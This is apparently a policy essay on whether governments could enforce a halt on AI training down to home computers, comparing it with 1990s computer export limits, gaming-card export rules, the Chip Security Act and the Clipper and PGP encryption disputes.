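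Many homes already have the hardware for attestation. To stop AI training, a government would have to make attestation compulsory and extend it to individual programs, because an approved operating system still runs any program the computer's owner writes, and a few hundred lines of code are enough to train a small language model. The graphics card would have to block any program that an authority hadn't approved. This would burden programmers, students and scientists most, since they write new programs all the time.

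Hundreds of millions of people have bought phones and games consoles that run only approved programs. Some owners defeat the restrictions, but most never try. But the people who write software for these devices need machines that run unapproved programs, and some of them are the AI researchers the government would most want to stop.

The hardware needed for monitoring isn't ready even for data centres. Rahman and Tajdari say that their detector would need readings nobody can tamper with, a secure channel to the inspector, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that adequate mechanisms for AI chips would take two to five years to develop. They also point out that owners can decline to install new firmware on the chips they already have. Inspectors can make up for weak hardware in a data centre by checking the machines in person, but they can't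 do this in everyone's home.

### Doctorow's argument

The writer Cory Doctorow thinks efforts like these are bound to fail. In *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011), he argued that nobody knows how to make a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the one someone wants to forbid. He said the nearest thing is a computer with spyware that monitors its owner and intervenes when it detects the forbidden program. He expected more disputes to follow those over copyright, because other industries and governments would want their own exceptions.

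One of Doctorow's examples, recounted in Mac Performance Guide's *Lockdown* (2015), is the software that Sony secretly included on 6 million music CDs. It watched for attempts to copy the music and hid itself from the computer's owner. After researchers exposed it in 2005, Sony's music company recalled the discs. Singularity Weblog's *Copyright Was Just The Beginning* quotes a passage in which Doctorow fears "a world of ubiquitous malware". He wants people to find ways to reduce the harm from computers without using spyware.

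Doctorow's claim has some mathematical support. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will behave in a given way. A perfect filter for AI training is therefore impossible if the computer must also run every other program. But the theorem doesn't rule out a filter that is right nearly all the time, or one that blocks every program it can't classify. Doctorow's argument is therefore strongest against someone who wants a perfect filter that inconveniences no one else.

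A government could also limit how much a computer calculates without inspecting its programs to see what the calculations are for. For example, it could require every graphics card to stop after the equivalent of 2.4 hours a day of heavy matrix arithmetic, which most gamers could accept. But this quota would cut what a card can do in a year only tenfold, which would offset about two years of progress at threefold a year. After that, the quota would have to shrink again. It would also need hardware that owners couldn't alter.

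EFF-Austin's *Not a war on computing* replied to Doctorow that heavy computing was moving from people's own machines to the "cloud", data centres that people use over the internet. If that went far enough, governments could monitor the data centres and leave simple home machines alone. Scher and colleagues similarly propose that the government move the chips in small clusters to a monitored facility and let their owners keep using them remotely. Gamers could also rent a remote graphics card, but they would depend on the company that ran it, which could see much of what they did. Tens of millions of people a year still prefer to buy their own card.

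### Whether partial enforcement is enough

Another reply to Doctorow is that laws rarely need to work perfectly. Copy protection can be worth having if it stops most customers from copying films. MIRI's Malo Bourgon takes a similar view of an agreement on superintelligence. But a film company loses only one sale when someone copies a film, whereas MIRI fears even a single superintelligence.

Even on MIRI's view, most illegal training runs would fail to produce anything dangerous. How long partial enforcement would protect people depends on how many people try to build a superintelligence, how many of them enforcement stops, and how often the rest succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year would try at home if nothing stopped them, and that each attempt has a 1% chance of success.

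| Share of attempts that enforcement stops | Average time until the first success | Chance of no success in 10 years | Chance of no success in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 weeks | almost zero | almost zero |
| 90% | 1 year | almost zero | almost zero |
| 99% | 10 years | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 100 years | 90% | 74% |

Stopping 99% of attempts would therefore be extremely valuable to someone who wanted a few more years to finish alignment research, but it would probably fail during the thirty-year halt that Yudkowsky once thought necessary. If only ten people a year would try, stopping 90% of them would let one attempt through each year, the same as stopping 99.9% of a thousand. The risk also grows with time if methods keep improving, because more people can then make the attempt and each is more likely to succeed.

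Nothing that governments or companies have done to ordinary computers suggests that they could stop 99.9% of determined people. They might come close if very few people had the necessary skill and most of them were unwilling to risk prison. In that case, MIRI's plan to track researchers would make more sense than monitoring 193 million gaming PCs.

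## Export controls that have already reached consumer machines

The American government has restricted exports of computing hardware by speed twice in the past thirty years, and both times a consumer product ended up above the limit, first a desktop computer in 1999 and then a gaming graphics card in 2023. Neither rule affected what Americans could own or do at home, so both are imperfect precedents for enforcing a halt. They are still the best evidence of how officials behave when a limit on computing power covers consumer products.

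### A limit that kept rising

After the Cold War, the United States still required a licence to export fast computers to many countries, because such machines help engineers design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from a machine's specifications. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that in 1992 the Commerce Department defined a high-performance computer as one above 195 MTOPS. Until then, American companies had made nearly all of the world's few supercomputers, so the rule was fairly simple to apply.

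In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies needed no licence, a second group faced a fairly high limit, and countries in the fourth tier, such as Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. Most of the dispute was about the third tier, about fifty countries including China, Russia and India. The table shows the speed above which exporters needed a licence to sell to those countries.

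| Date of change | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 (before the tiers) | 195 |
| 1994 (before the tiers) | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| August 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers (6,500 for military ones from January 2000) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

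The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, or about twofold a year. Over the same period, a limit that fell threefold a year would drop almost 60,000-fold.

The administration repeatedly raised the limit because ordinary products kept catching up with it. From July 1999 it reviewed the figures every six months to keep pace with new processors (Federal Register, 2000). By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many were faster than the machines that had needed a licence for export to civilian buyers in China eight years earlier.

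Officials chose the new limits by looking at what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 they expected computers with eight processors and a speed of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. *Export Controls* (2000), a review by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, criticised this method. The law required the president to report every military use of computers up to the new limit. An earlier government-sponsored study had listed 172 such uses, but the president's report mentioned only 22 and didn't assess how any of them would affect national security.

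### The Power Mac and the PlayStation

Apple released the Power Mac G4 desktop computer on 31 August 1999. TechJunkie rates the 450 MHz model at 2,775 MTOPS. Steve Jobs, who ran Apple, boasted that the government classed it as a supercomputer and barred Apple from exporting it to more than fifty countries. A television advertisement showed the computer surrounded by tanks and called PCs with Intel's Pentium chip "harmless", according to Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”*.

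Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* also calls the restriction a ban, but for most buyers it was much milder. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), which took effect four weeks before the launch, required a licence for civilian buyers in third-tier countries only above 12,300 MTOPS. For a machine between 2,000 and 12,300 MTOPS, the exporter had to notify the government and could go ahead unless an agency objected within ten days. Military buyers needed a licence for a G4.

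Officials already thought the lower figure was obsolete, and stated in the same rule that computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less had become too widely available to control. But a 1997 law made the president wait about six months before raising the notification level, so the G4 stayed above it until 23 January 2000. Congress later cut the wait to sixty days.

Japan's trade ministry first restricted exports of Sony's PlayStation 2 in March 2000 because of its encryption, according to Hong, writing for a games-industry site. In April the ministry added that the console's components might be useful in weapons. Parts of the machine processed images quickly enough to resemble a missile guidance system, according to newspaper reports cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*.

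Anyone exporting more than $472 worth of goods with a possible military use from Japan needed a permit. A PlayStation 2 cost $376, so a traveller could legally take one console out of the country without a permit, but not two. The maximum penalty was five years in prison. Sony had already sold 1.4 million consoles in Japan.

These controls didn't last long either. Sony told reporters that they meant little more than extra paperwork, according to Widescreen Review. By 19 April the ministry had simplified the procedure, and the magazine's *Japan Eases Export Limits On Sony PlayStation2* (2000) quotes the minister's explanation that the console was "after all, a general-purpose product". Its capabilities hadn't changed since March, but the ministry had decided that such a popular product wasn't worth treating as a weapon part.

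### Why officials gave up on controlling the hardware

The General Accounting Office called the American system ineffective in December 2000, mainly because people could link many slow computers together. The rule limited individual machines, so anyone could buy a roomful of machines below the limit without a licence. Engineers had already built clusters from ordinary parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. One of the office's photographs shows a cluster at a research centre in India, a third-tier country.

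MTOPS was also a poor measure. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out how fast the machine could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. In 1997, a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two.

Officials at the Los Alamos National Laboratory told the auditors that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. This slowed people down, but nobody thought it would stop a government that wanted to design weapons.

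In January 2001, ten days before the Clinton administration left office, the White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) conceded that there were "no meaningful or effective control measures for computer hardware" that could deal with faster processors and easier clustering. The administration wanted to abolish most of the limits, but the 1997 law required them, so it raised the third-tier limit to 85,000 MTOPS instead. That was the speed of 32 Pentium III processors, which the Defense Department believed "relatively unskilled individuals" could easily link together, according to the White House's *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (2001).

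The administration planned to rely on controlling specialised software instead. A reporter asked how that could be easier, since software crosses borders more readily than computers do. The officials answered that they meant large programs written for weapons work, many based on classified data from real tests. A country without those programs couldn't get much military use out of a fast computer.

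MIRI's research restrictions resemble this plan because they would control knowledge so that governments wouldn't have to control every machine. But the weapons programs were already secret in 2001, while many AI methods, datasets and finished models are already public.

The General Accounting Office (GAO) doubted that the hardware was beyond control. In testimony based on its 1998 review, *Export Controls*, it found that third-tier countries couldn't buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions, and that American companies hadn't reported losing sales there to foreign competitors. This suggests the limit still had some effect when the administration was raising it. After the next president, George W. Bush, raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, GAO concluded that the increase was "not adequately justified", according to IT World Canada's *GAO*.

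Commercial pressure also favoured higher limits. American computer companies made more than half their sales abroad, and the White House argued that national security depended on a healthy computer industry. Sales to the third tier were only 5% to 10% of the total, but that tier included China and India, two of the world's largest and fastest-growing economies. The repeated increases therefore don't prove that lower limits were technically impossible, because officials also had other good reasons to want higher ones.

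The 1997 law required officials to visit buyers in third-tier countries after a sale and confirm that each fast computer was where it should be. By January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections, McLoughlin and Fergusson report, including some for computers no longer fast enough to be worth controlling. A falling limit would instead add machines to the inspectors' list with each reduction.

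### A new measure that spared ordinary computers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with a measure designed to separate supercomputers from other computers. The new formula counts only arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations use. It multiplies the speed of vector processors, a type found in specialised supercomputers, by 0.9 and the speed of other processors by 0.3. The limit of 0.75 "weighted teraflops" therefore allowed 2.5 trillion operations per second from ordinary processors but only about 0.83 trillion from vector processors.

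Officials fitted the measure to a class of expensive, custom-built machines that they had found mattered most for national security and could still be controlled. They expected fewer licence applications and less trouble for owners of personal computers. They also acknowledged that China had already used ordinary parts to build clusters that ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. The GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the president's explanation didn't fully meet the law's requirements.

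A coalition enforcing a halt would have trouble repeating this. The 2006 measure works because PCs are much worse than supercomputers at the kind of arithmetic it counts. AI training mostly uses 8-bit and 16-bit matrix arithmetic, and gaming cards are very good at that.

### The gaming card in the AI chip rules

The United States began restricting exports of the fastest AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it tightened the rule using Total Processing Performance (TPP), which the MIRI draft also uses. Exporters then needed permission to send China any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including chips made for games.

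The RTX 4090, which had gone on sale in 2022, was slightly over the limit. In its fastest 16-bit mode it performs about 330 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of about 5,290, a third of an H100's. The newer but cheaper RTX 5080 has a TPP of about 3,600, which is below the limit, while the RTX 5090 is well above it.

The government restricted gaming cards less than data-centre chips, and which rules apply depends partly on how a company markets its product. A chip designed or marketed for data centres can need a licence with a TPP as low as 1,600 if its performance per unit of area is high enough. A gaming card below 4,800 is exempt. Above that, the seller can apply to use an exception by notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, which may refuse.

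NVIDIA responded by making slower cards for China. The RTX 4090 D, which appeared about ten weeks after the new rule, has 11% fewer processing cores than the RTX 4090 and a TPP of about 4,710. For the next generation, NVIDIA made the RTX 5090 D, which keeps all of the RTX 5090's cores but is about 29% slower at AI arithmetic, with a TPP of 4,750. In August 2025 it released a second version with 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32.

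These cards show that a manufacturer can adapt a consumer product to a legal limit within months, and can slow down AI work while leaving games largely unaffected. This is encouraging for anyone who would rather impose limits at the factory than inspect people's homes. But NVIDIA only had to cut performance once per generation because the limit stayed at 4,800. If the limit had started falling threefold a year when each card came out, the cut to the 4090 would have offset about five weeks of the fall, and the cut to the 5090 less than four months.

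The wider policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which would have required licences for advanced AI chips almost everywhere and sorted countries into three groups, much like the tiers of the 1990s. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

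In January 2026 BIS also relaxed its policy on China. Its default had been to refuse licences for chips as fast as NVIDIA's H200, a data-centre chip with about the same computing speed as the H100. It now considers applications for such chips case by case, under conditions that include a cap on how many a company may sell. The figure of 4,800 did not change, but an exporter might now get a licence for a chip with more than three times that score.

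### Whether gaming cards can replace data-centre chips

The exception for gaming cards might let China build a supercomputer out of them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, simulated this possibility up to 2035 in a study written before OpenAI released GPT-5. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* compares three scenarios in which Chinese organisations stockpile as many high-end gaming cards as they can:

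| Scenario | What the buyers do | How plausible IAPS finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Import cards legally, but not so many that the United States tightens its rules | Likely, if controls on Chinese chip-making mostly work and policy on gaming cards doesn't change much |
| Massive investment | Spend heavily on legal imports and keep broad access to the market | Implausible, because BIS would probably react; an upper bound |
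| Improved enforcement | Import fewer cards legally and get others through illicit trade | A test of what better policy would achieve |

IAPS estimates that a well-funded effort could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards in ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number to about a third. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips and offer three to six times as much theoretical speed per dollar.

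Gaming cards are less useful in practice than data-centre chips. The licence for NVIDIA's drivers forbids using the cards in data centres, they don't fit well in server racks, and their memory is slower. IAPS thinks good engineers could overcome most of these problems, and it cites reports that Chinese workshops already refit gaming cards with more memory. It still estimates that data-centre chips would be about three times as fast as gaming cards at training large models in 2025, and five times as fast by 2035.

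With a stockpile of this size, China could quickly have reproduced GPT-4 and, within five years, trained a model with as much computation as IAPS expected GPT-5 to use. But China wouldn't have kept up with the leading companies. The stockpile would probably have provided at most about a fifth of the computing power that IAPS forecast from China's own AI chips, so China would have little reason to build one if those chips turned out well.

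The study's main lesson for a halt concerns clusters. At half their top 16-bit speed, 100,000 RTX 4090s would perform 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit on a training run, in about 17 hours. At a third of that speed, they would take a little over two days. The draft would forbid such a cluster outside a monitored facility from the first day, because it adds up all the chips that work together. This closes the loophole that defeated the MTOPS limit, at least on paper. But inspectors would still have to find the cluster, and measured by TPP, the draft's limit of sixteen H100s equals only about 48 RTX 4090s.

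IAPS recommends that BIS keep the distinction between gaming and data-centre chips for now, because nobody has proposed a technical definition that chip designers couldn't get around. In the meantime, it says BIS should monitor where gaming cards go, and refuse the exception to blacklisted organisations and for any future card that is very suitable for large AI projects. It also recommends that manufacturers check their distributors, withdraw warranties and support from customers who put gaming cards in data centres, and increase the differences between the two kinds of chip.

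Most of these measures are based on the idea that gaming cards are dangerous only in large numbers. If training methods improved until one card was enough to train a dangerous model, one customer with a card at home would be as worrying as a data centre, and refusing to honour the card's warranty would not reduce the risk.

### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have location verification before companies export them. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes one method, in which a computer at a known location sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. The group thinks this method could locate the chip to within about 50 miles.

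As introduced, the bill covers chips by their category in the export rules and has no general exemption for gaming. It would therefore seem to cover an exported RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, whose TPP is above 4,800, but not the slower Chinese versions or most other gaming cards. It would not cover a card sold to an American customer for use in the United States.

The CAIS Action Fund says that the owner would control the software, which wouldn't reveal what a chip was computing. The manufacturer would keep the location data and alert the government only if there were credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The bill also states that it doesn't require a kill switch. The group cites these limits in response to critics who compare the bill to the Clipper chip, the government's 1990s encryption device.

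The same limits would make the system of little use for enforcing a halt on home computers. It could show that a card had moved from Germany to China, but not whether someone in Germany was using a card to train an AI. A location accurate to 50 miles couldn't show whether a hundred cards were in one building or spread across a city. To enforce a training limit, a government would need information about how people use their computers, which the bill's supporters promise not to collect.

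### What a halt would need that export controls don't

Export controls apply when goods cross a border, where exporters already fill in forms and customs officers can inspect shipments. Under these controls, an American in 1999 could still buy any number of Power Macs and use them for anything legal. By contrast, a training limit would apply to machines people already own, for as long as they own them.

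Export controls also differ from a halt in their aim, which is to keep the United States ahead of its rivals. If American laboratories have much faster computers than Chinese laboratories do, the government can let China buy last year's computers and still keep its lead, so it loses little by raising the limit as everyone's machines improve. A halt is meant to prevent anyone, including the governments enforcing it, from building a superintelligence, so raising the limit for everyone would defeat its purpose.

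When consumer machines reached the export limit in the 1990s, officials raised it, and they kept raising it for a decade. A halt would require governments to keep lowering the limit on AI training compute after it had reached machines that millions of their own citizens use. This history contains no example of a government doing that. It is weaker evidence that no government could, because officials in 2000 weren't afraid that a fast desktop computer might kill everyone. They believed that a foreign weapons programme needed secret data and skilled people as well as computing power, and they were willing to accept the extra risk.

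The United States kept one limit far below the speed of a home computer. For countries that it accused of supporting terrorism, the threshold was still 6 MTOPS, about the speed of a 1985 Intel 386 processor, when officials converted it to the new measure in 2006. By then, an ordinary desktop was at least a thousand times as fast. Officials could leave that limit alone for years because it restricted buyers in a few hostile countries and had little effect on American companies and voters, whereas a limit on home computers would restrict the voters themselves.

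## What the 1990s encryption disputes show

While American officials were raising the export limit on fast computers, they were also trying to control encryption software, which could run on almost any PC. It scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Intelligence agencies and the police worried that encryption would make wiretaps useless. They fought programmers, companies and civil-liberties groups over it for most of the 1990s, and by the end of 2000 the government had given up most of its controls. The dispute is probably the closest precedent for a fight over what people may compute on their own machines.

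### Encryption as a munition

Americans could legally encrypt anything within the United States, but the government classed encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Even someone offering a free program for download needed one, as the cryptographer Matt Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*.

From 1992, companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if its encryption keys were only 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, too few to keep a secret for long, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a review by a panel of American experts. In 1995 a French researcher found a 40-bit key in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. A few months later, a student at the Massachusetts Institute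 of Technology also found one in eight days, using a single $83,000 graphics computer that tested 830,000 keys a second. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key at that rate would take about 2,750 years.

The panel looked for an analytical reason for choosing 40 bits and couldn't find one. It guessed that the number was a political compromise.

A fixed limit on key length becomes more restrictive over time, unlike a fixed limit on training compute, which becomes less so. Every time computers double in speed, a key in effect loses one bit of strength, so the 40-bit limit gave users less protection each year. Tech Monitor reported that the panel therefore recommended making 56-bit products easy to export and raising the threshold periodically. As with the limit on fast computers, officials could quiet complaints by letting the threshold rise, but a coalition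 enforcing a halt couldn't let its limit rise.

The export rule also weakened encryption inside the United States. Netscape sold Americans a boxed version of its web browser with strong encryption, but the downloadable version had shorter, weaker keys because foreigners could get it too. Most Americans used the download because it was more convenient. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and many found it cheaper to make one product with weak encryption for everyone.

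Officials even claimed control over products that had no encryption if users could add it. A general-purpose computer is similar, because its owner can always add software that trains an AI.

### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted ordinary telephone calls. The government feared that criminals would buy it, so the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hurriedly designed an alternative. Officials persuaded AT&T to use the NSA's design. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced it on 16 April as the Clipper chip. The chip encrypted calls strongly, with 80-bit keys, but gave the government a way to decrypt them.

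The method was called key escrow. Every chip had its own permanent secret key, and the government kept a copy in two halves, each held by a different agency. For each call, the two chips agreed on a temporary key. The sending chip also transmitted a 128-bit "access field", which contained its serial number (32 bits), the temporary key encrypted with the chip's permanent key (80 bits), and a checksum for detecting errors (16 bits). To listen to a call, the police would go through these steps:

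1. They record the call and unlock the access field with a key common to all Clipper chips. This reveals the serial number, but the temporary key is still encrypted.
2. They send the serial number and proof of a lawful wiretap to the two agencies, and each returns its half of that chip's permanent key.
3. They combine the halves and use the result to decrypt the temporary key.
4. They use the temporary key to decrypt the call.

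The Clipper scheme was voluntary. When asked whether it would restrict stronger encryption if Clipper failed, the White House said it wasn't proposing a ban, but it also didn't accept that every American was entitled to "an unbreakable commercial encryption product".

Blaze, who then worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tested a card containing a related chip that the NSA had given him. He wanted to find out what stopped people from using the strong encryption without sending a valid access field. The receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had checked the field, but it didn't have the sender's permanent key, so it could check only the checksum. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random access fields and expect one to pass after about 65,536 attempts. The other person's chip would then accept the call, but the police couldn't decrypt it.

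Blaze's draft paper was on the front page of the New York Times in 1994. NIST, the government's standards agency, replied that June in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the trick didn't help outsiders eavesdrop. Blaze himself had estimated that it would take 28 minutes, too long to wait for a phone call to connect. NIST said the designers had known that a determined user could defeat the access field and had accepted this. It added that anyone who wanted to avoid wiretaps would more likely buy a device without key escrow.

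NIST was right about the limits of the attack, but in its last point it conceded that Clipper couldn't catch a careful criminal. The flaw was avoidable, since a 64-bit checksum would have required about 280 trillion times as many attempts. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without the flaw. The database of keys would have been a tempting target for spies, and Clipper required special hardware when software could encrypt messages at almost no cost. AT&T's phone device cost more than $1,000, and no other company made a full product with the chip.

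The public also disliked the proposal. In a 1994 article quoted by MIT OpenCourseWare (2005), Stewart Baker, a former chief lawyer of the NSA, mocked its opponents as "people who couldn't go to Woodstock because they had too much trig homework". But many people opposed it, and it was dead by 1996, according to EFF, a digital-rights group.

### The PGP investigation

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. In June 1991 someone posted it to Usenet, an early system of internet discussion groups, and it spread abroad. A federal grand jury investigated whether this was an illegal export and subpoenaed two publishers that sold versions of the program, as Markoff (1993) reported in *Federal Inquiry on Software Examines Privacy Programs*. The maximum sentence was 51 months in prison, according to Arthur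 in The Independent.

Zimmermann maintained that he hadn't put PGP on the internet. Prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). They gave no reason. One of them warned that the law hadn't changed and that anyone planning to distribute encryption should ask the State Department first (The Irish Times, *Zimmermann case dropped*). By then people all over the world had copies of PGP, and a conviction would not have removed those copies.

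### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein challenged the export rules in court. The rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which are common tools for turning data of any length into a short fingerprint. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein wanted to make a point about this distinction, so he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program that showed how to turn a hash function into a cipher. It filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export the program, an explanation in plain English and even his academic paper, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper.

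A federal district court ruled in Bernstein's favour in 1997, and the ruling is still the leading case on encryption and free speech, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States*. The government appealed and lost again, by two votes to one, in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The majority reasoned that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read, because cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts almost never allow.

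The government argued that code is different because it makes a computer do something. The judges answered that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" couldn't cancel the protection. The dissenting judge thought function was decisive, since most people who download encryption software want to hide their messages and have no interest in reading the code.

Bernstein won on appeal, but the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in a September 1999 order so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The opinion is therefore useful as an argument but isn't binding on any court.

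Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials had told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but might need a licence to export it in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code. But the judges added that courts should consider what the code does when weighing a restriction on it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. They sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether it did here, because the government had just changed the rules.

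### How the controls ended

The government loosened its controls in stages. In December 1996 it moved non-military encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's control. Two years later it eased exports to insurers, online merchants, health-care users and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, according to the Bureau of Export Administration (1999). The bureau's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) went much further. From January 2000, it let companies export any encryption product to private users abroad, and retail products to governments too. In October 2000 the government removed a 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

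The police could still investigate. Blaze reports that American authorities carried out 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, met encryption in six of them and got the evidence they wanted in all six. Encryption protects a message in transit, but the readable text usually exists on somebody's computer, where investigators can get it by other means.

This outcome made giving up look wise. Officials had other ways to catch criminals and could tolerate an occasional failure. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, governments that abandoned a halt would have no comparable fallback. Blaze's explanation still suggests that the police could search the home computers of people they already suspect, instead of monitoring everyone. But wiretap investigators usually start with a suspect, and someone training an AI at home may have given nobody a reason to suspect them.

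### Whether the same causes would defeat a compute limit

A major reason the encryption controls failed was that software is easy to copy. The National Research Council noted that governments could control encryption hardware in about the same way as ordinary weapons, but that one program smuggled abroad could be copied perfectly any number of times. Algorithms were even harder to control, because people could carry them across a border in their heads. Defenders of a halt can use the same distinction between hardware and software. Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and developers need thousands of them for the most advanced AI.

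A halt would have to control several things, and people can copy some of them:

| Thing to control | Can people copy it? | Closest counterpart in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre chips | No | Encryption hardware |
| Home computers | No, but they already own huge numbers | PCs that could run PGP |
| Trained open-weight models | Yes | PGP itself |
| Training methods | Yes | Published ciphers |

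Foreign suppliers were another problem for American export controls. By March 1996, a survey by the company Trusted Information Systems had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide. An American firm could also legally sell a product without encryption to a foreign partner that would add it. A limit on chips would be easier to enforce because one Taiwanese company makes most advanced processors, but restrictions on research don't have that advantage.

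The National Research Council concluded that the controls did slow the spread of encryption, which was one of their purposes. American companies dominated the market, and few foreign ones built encryption into everyday software. Many of the standalone foreign products were badly designed, including a British one that accepted a single-character key. But the major powers had their own unbreakable ciphers, which American export rules couldn't affect.

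The encryption controls delayed ordinary customers' access to strong encryption but didn't stop the most capable targets from getting it. This is encouraging for a research ban that only needs to slow most people down, since it shows that publishing an algorithm doesn't immediately give everyone a good product. It is much less encouraging if the danger comes from a few skilled people or a hostile government.

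Commercial pressure to loosen the rules would probably be stronger this time. The encryption rules made an early exception for banks, and many more businesses had reason to want one as online shopping grew. The MIRI draft reduces this pressure by letting companies keep using existing AI, but they would still want better models. When the limit reached gaming PCs, chip makers and their customers would have another reason to object.

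A flaw like the one Blaze found would matter most in home computers. As with Clipper, the government would have to rely on hardware or software controlled by people who might want to cheat. If the government monitored many millions of machines, a single flaw could affect all of them at once. Designers have better tools than the NSA used in 1993, but they would be defending the system against people with years to study it.

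Organised opposition would also probably grow as the limit fell. The MIRI draft would at first restrict the few thousand people who train large models. A rule covering gaming cards would affect tens of millions, who would have the same complaint people had about Clipper, that the government was putting something in their machines to watch them.

### How far the physical difference goes

Critics such as Cory Doctorow and Adam Thierer regard limits on private computing as a continuation of the 1990s encryption disputes. The comparison has some merit for home computers but is much weaker for data centres. Officials in the 1990s tried to control software on machines that people already had, while the MIRI draft begins with hardware that hardly any individual owns.

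Most of what makes AI chips easy to control disappears as the limit falls. After about four years of threefold annual progress, the limit would reach a gaming card that anyone can buy in a shop. Having few manufacturers doesn't make it easier to control the cards people already own.

Even then, training an AI on a home computer would differ from running PGP. A PC in 1991 could encrypt an email in moments, so anyone who copied the program had everything they needed. Someone who copies a training method must still pay for a chip and perhaps a year of electricity. This difference makes a halt easier to maintain only while training a dangerous AI takes more computation than a home computer can supply.

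A finished open-weight model, by contrast, is already as easy to copy as PGP was.

### Whether chip location checks repeat Clipper

The comparison with Clipper returned in 2025 with the Chip Security Act, the bill to verify the location of exported AI chips. China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2025), called Clipper a precedent for the bill and described the 1990s scheme as a plan to put a chip in all electronic devices. That overstates Clipper, which was voluntary and began with telephones.

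American critics are mainly worried about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a mandatory mechanism could give attackers a new way in and might not locate chips reliably. It wrongly says that the flaw Blaze found in Clipper allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. The flaw let users keep the police out, but it didn't let anyone else in. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* objects on commercial grounds that a tracking mandate would make foreign customers suspect that American chips were under government control. NVIDIA has said that its chips should contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

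The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, rejects the comparison for three reasons. Clipper needed new hardware, but companies could add location checks with a software update. Clipper was meant to let the government read private messages, while a location check can't reveal what a chip is computing. Clipper also relied on a secret algorithm, whereas companies would run the location checks openly. The group adds that chip operators already collect more revealing data, such as each chip's power use. Other supporters point out that iPhones have similar location functions, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

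The rebuttal is convincing about content, because knowing roughly where a chip is doesn't reveal anyone's messages. It is less convincing about security, because the flaw Blaze found was a small mistake in a design by some of the world's best cryptographers, and a software update can contain mistakes too. The rebuttal also leaves out that Clipper was voluntary and the bill would be compulsory, which favours the critics.

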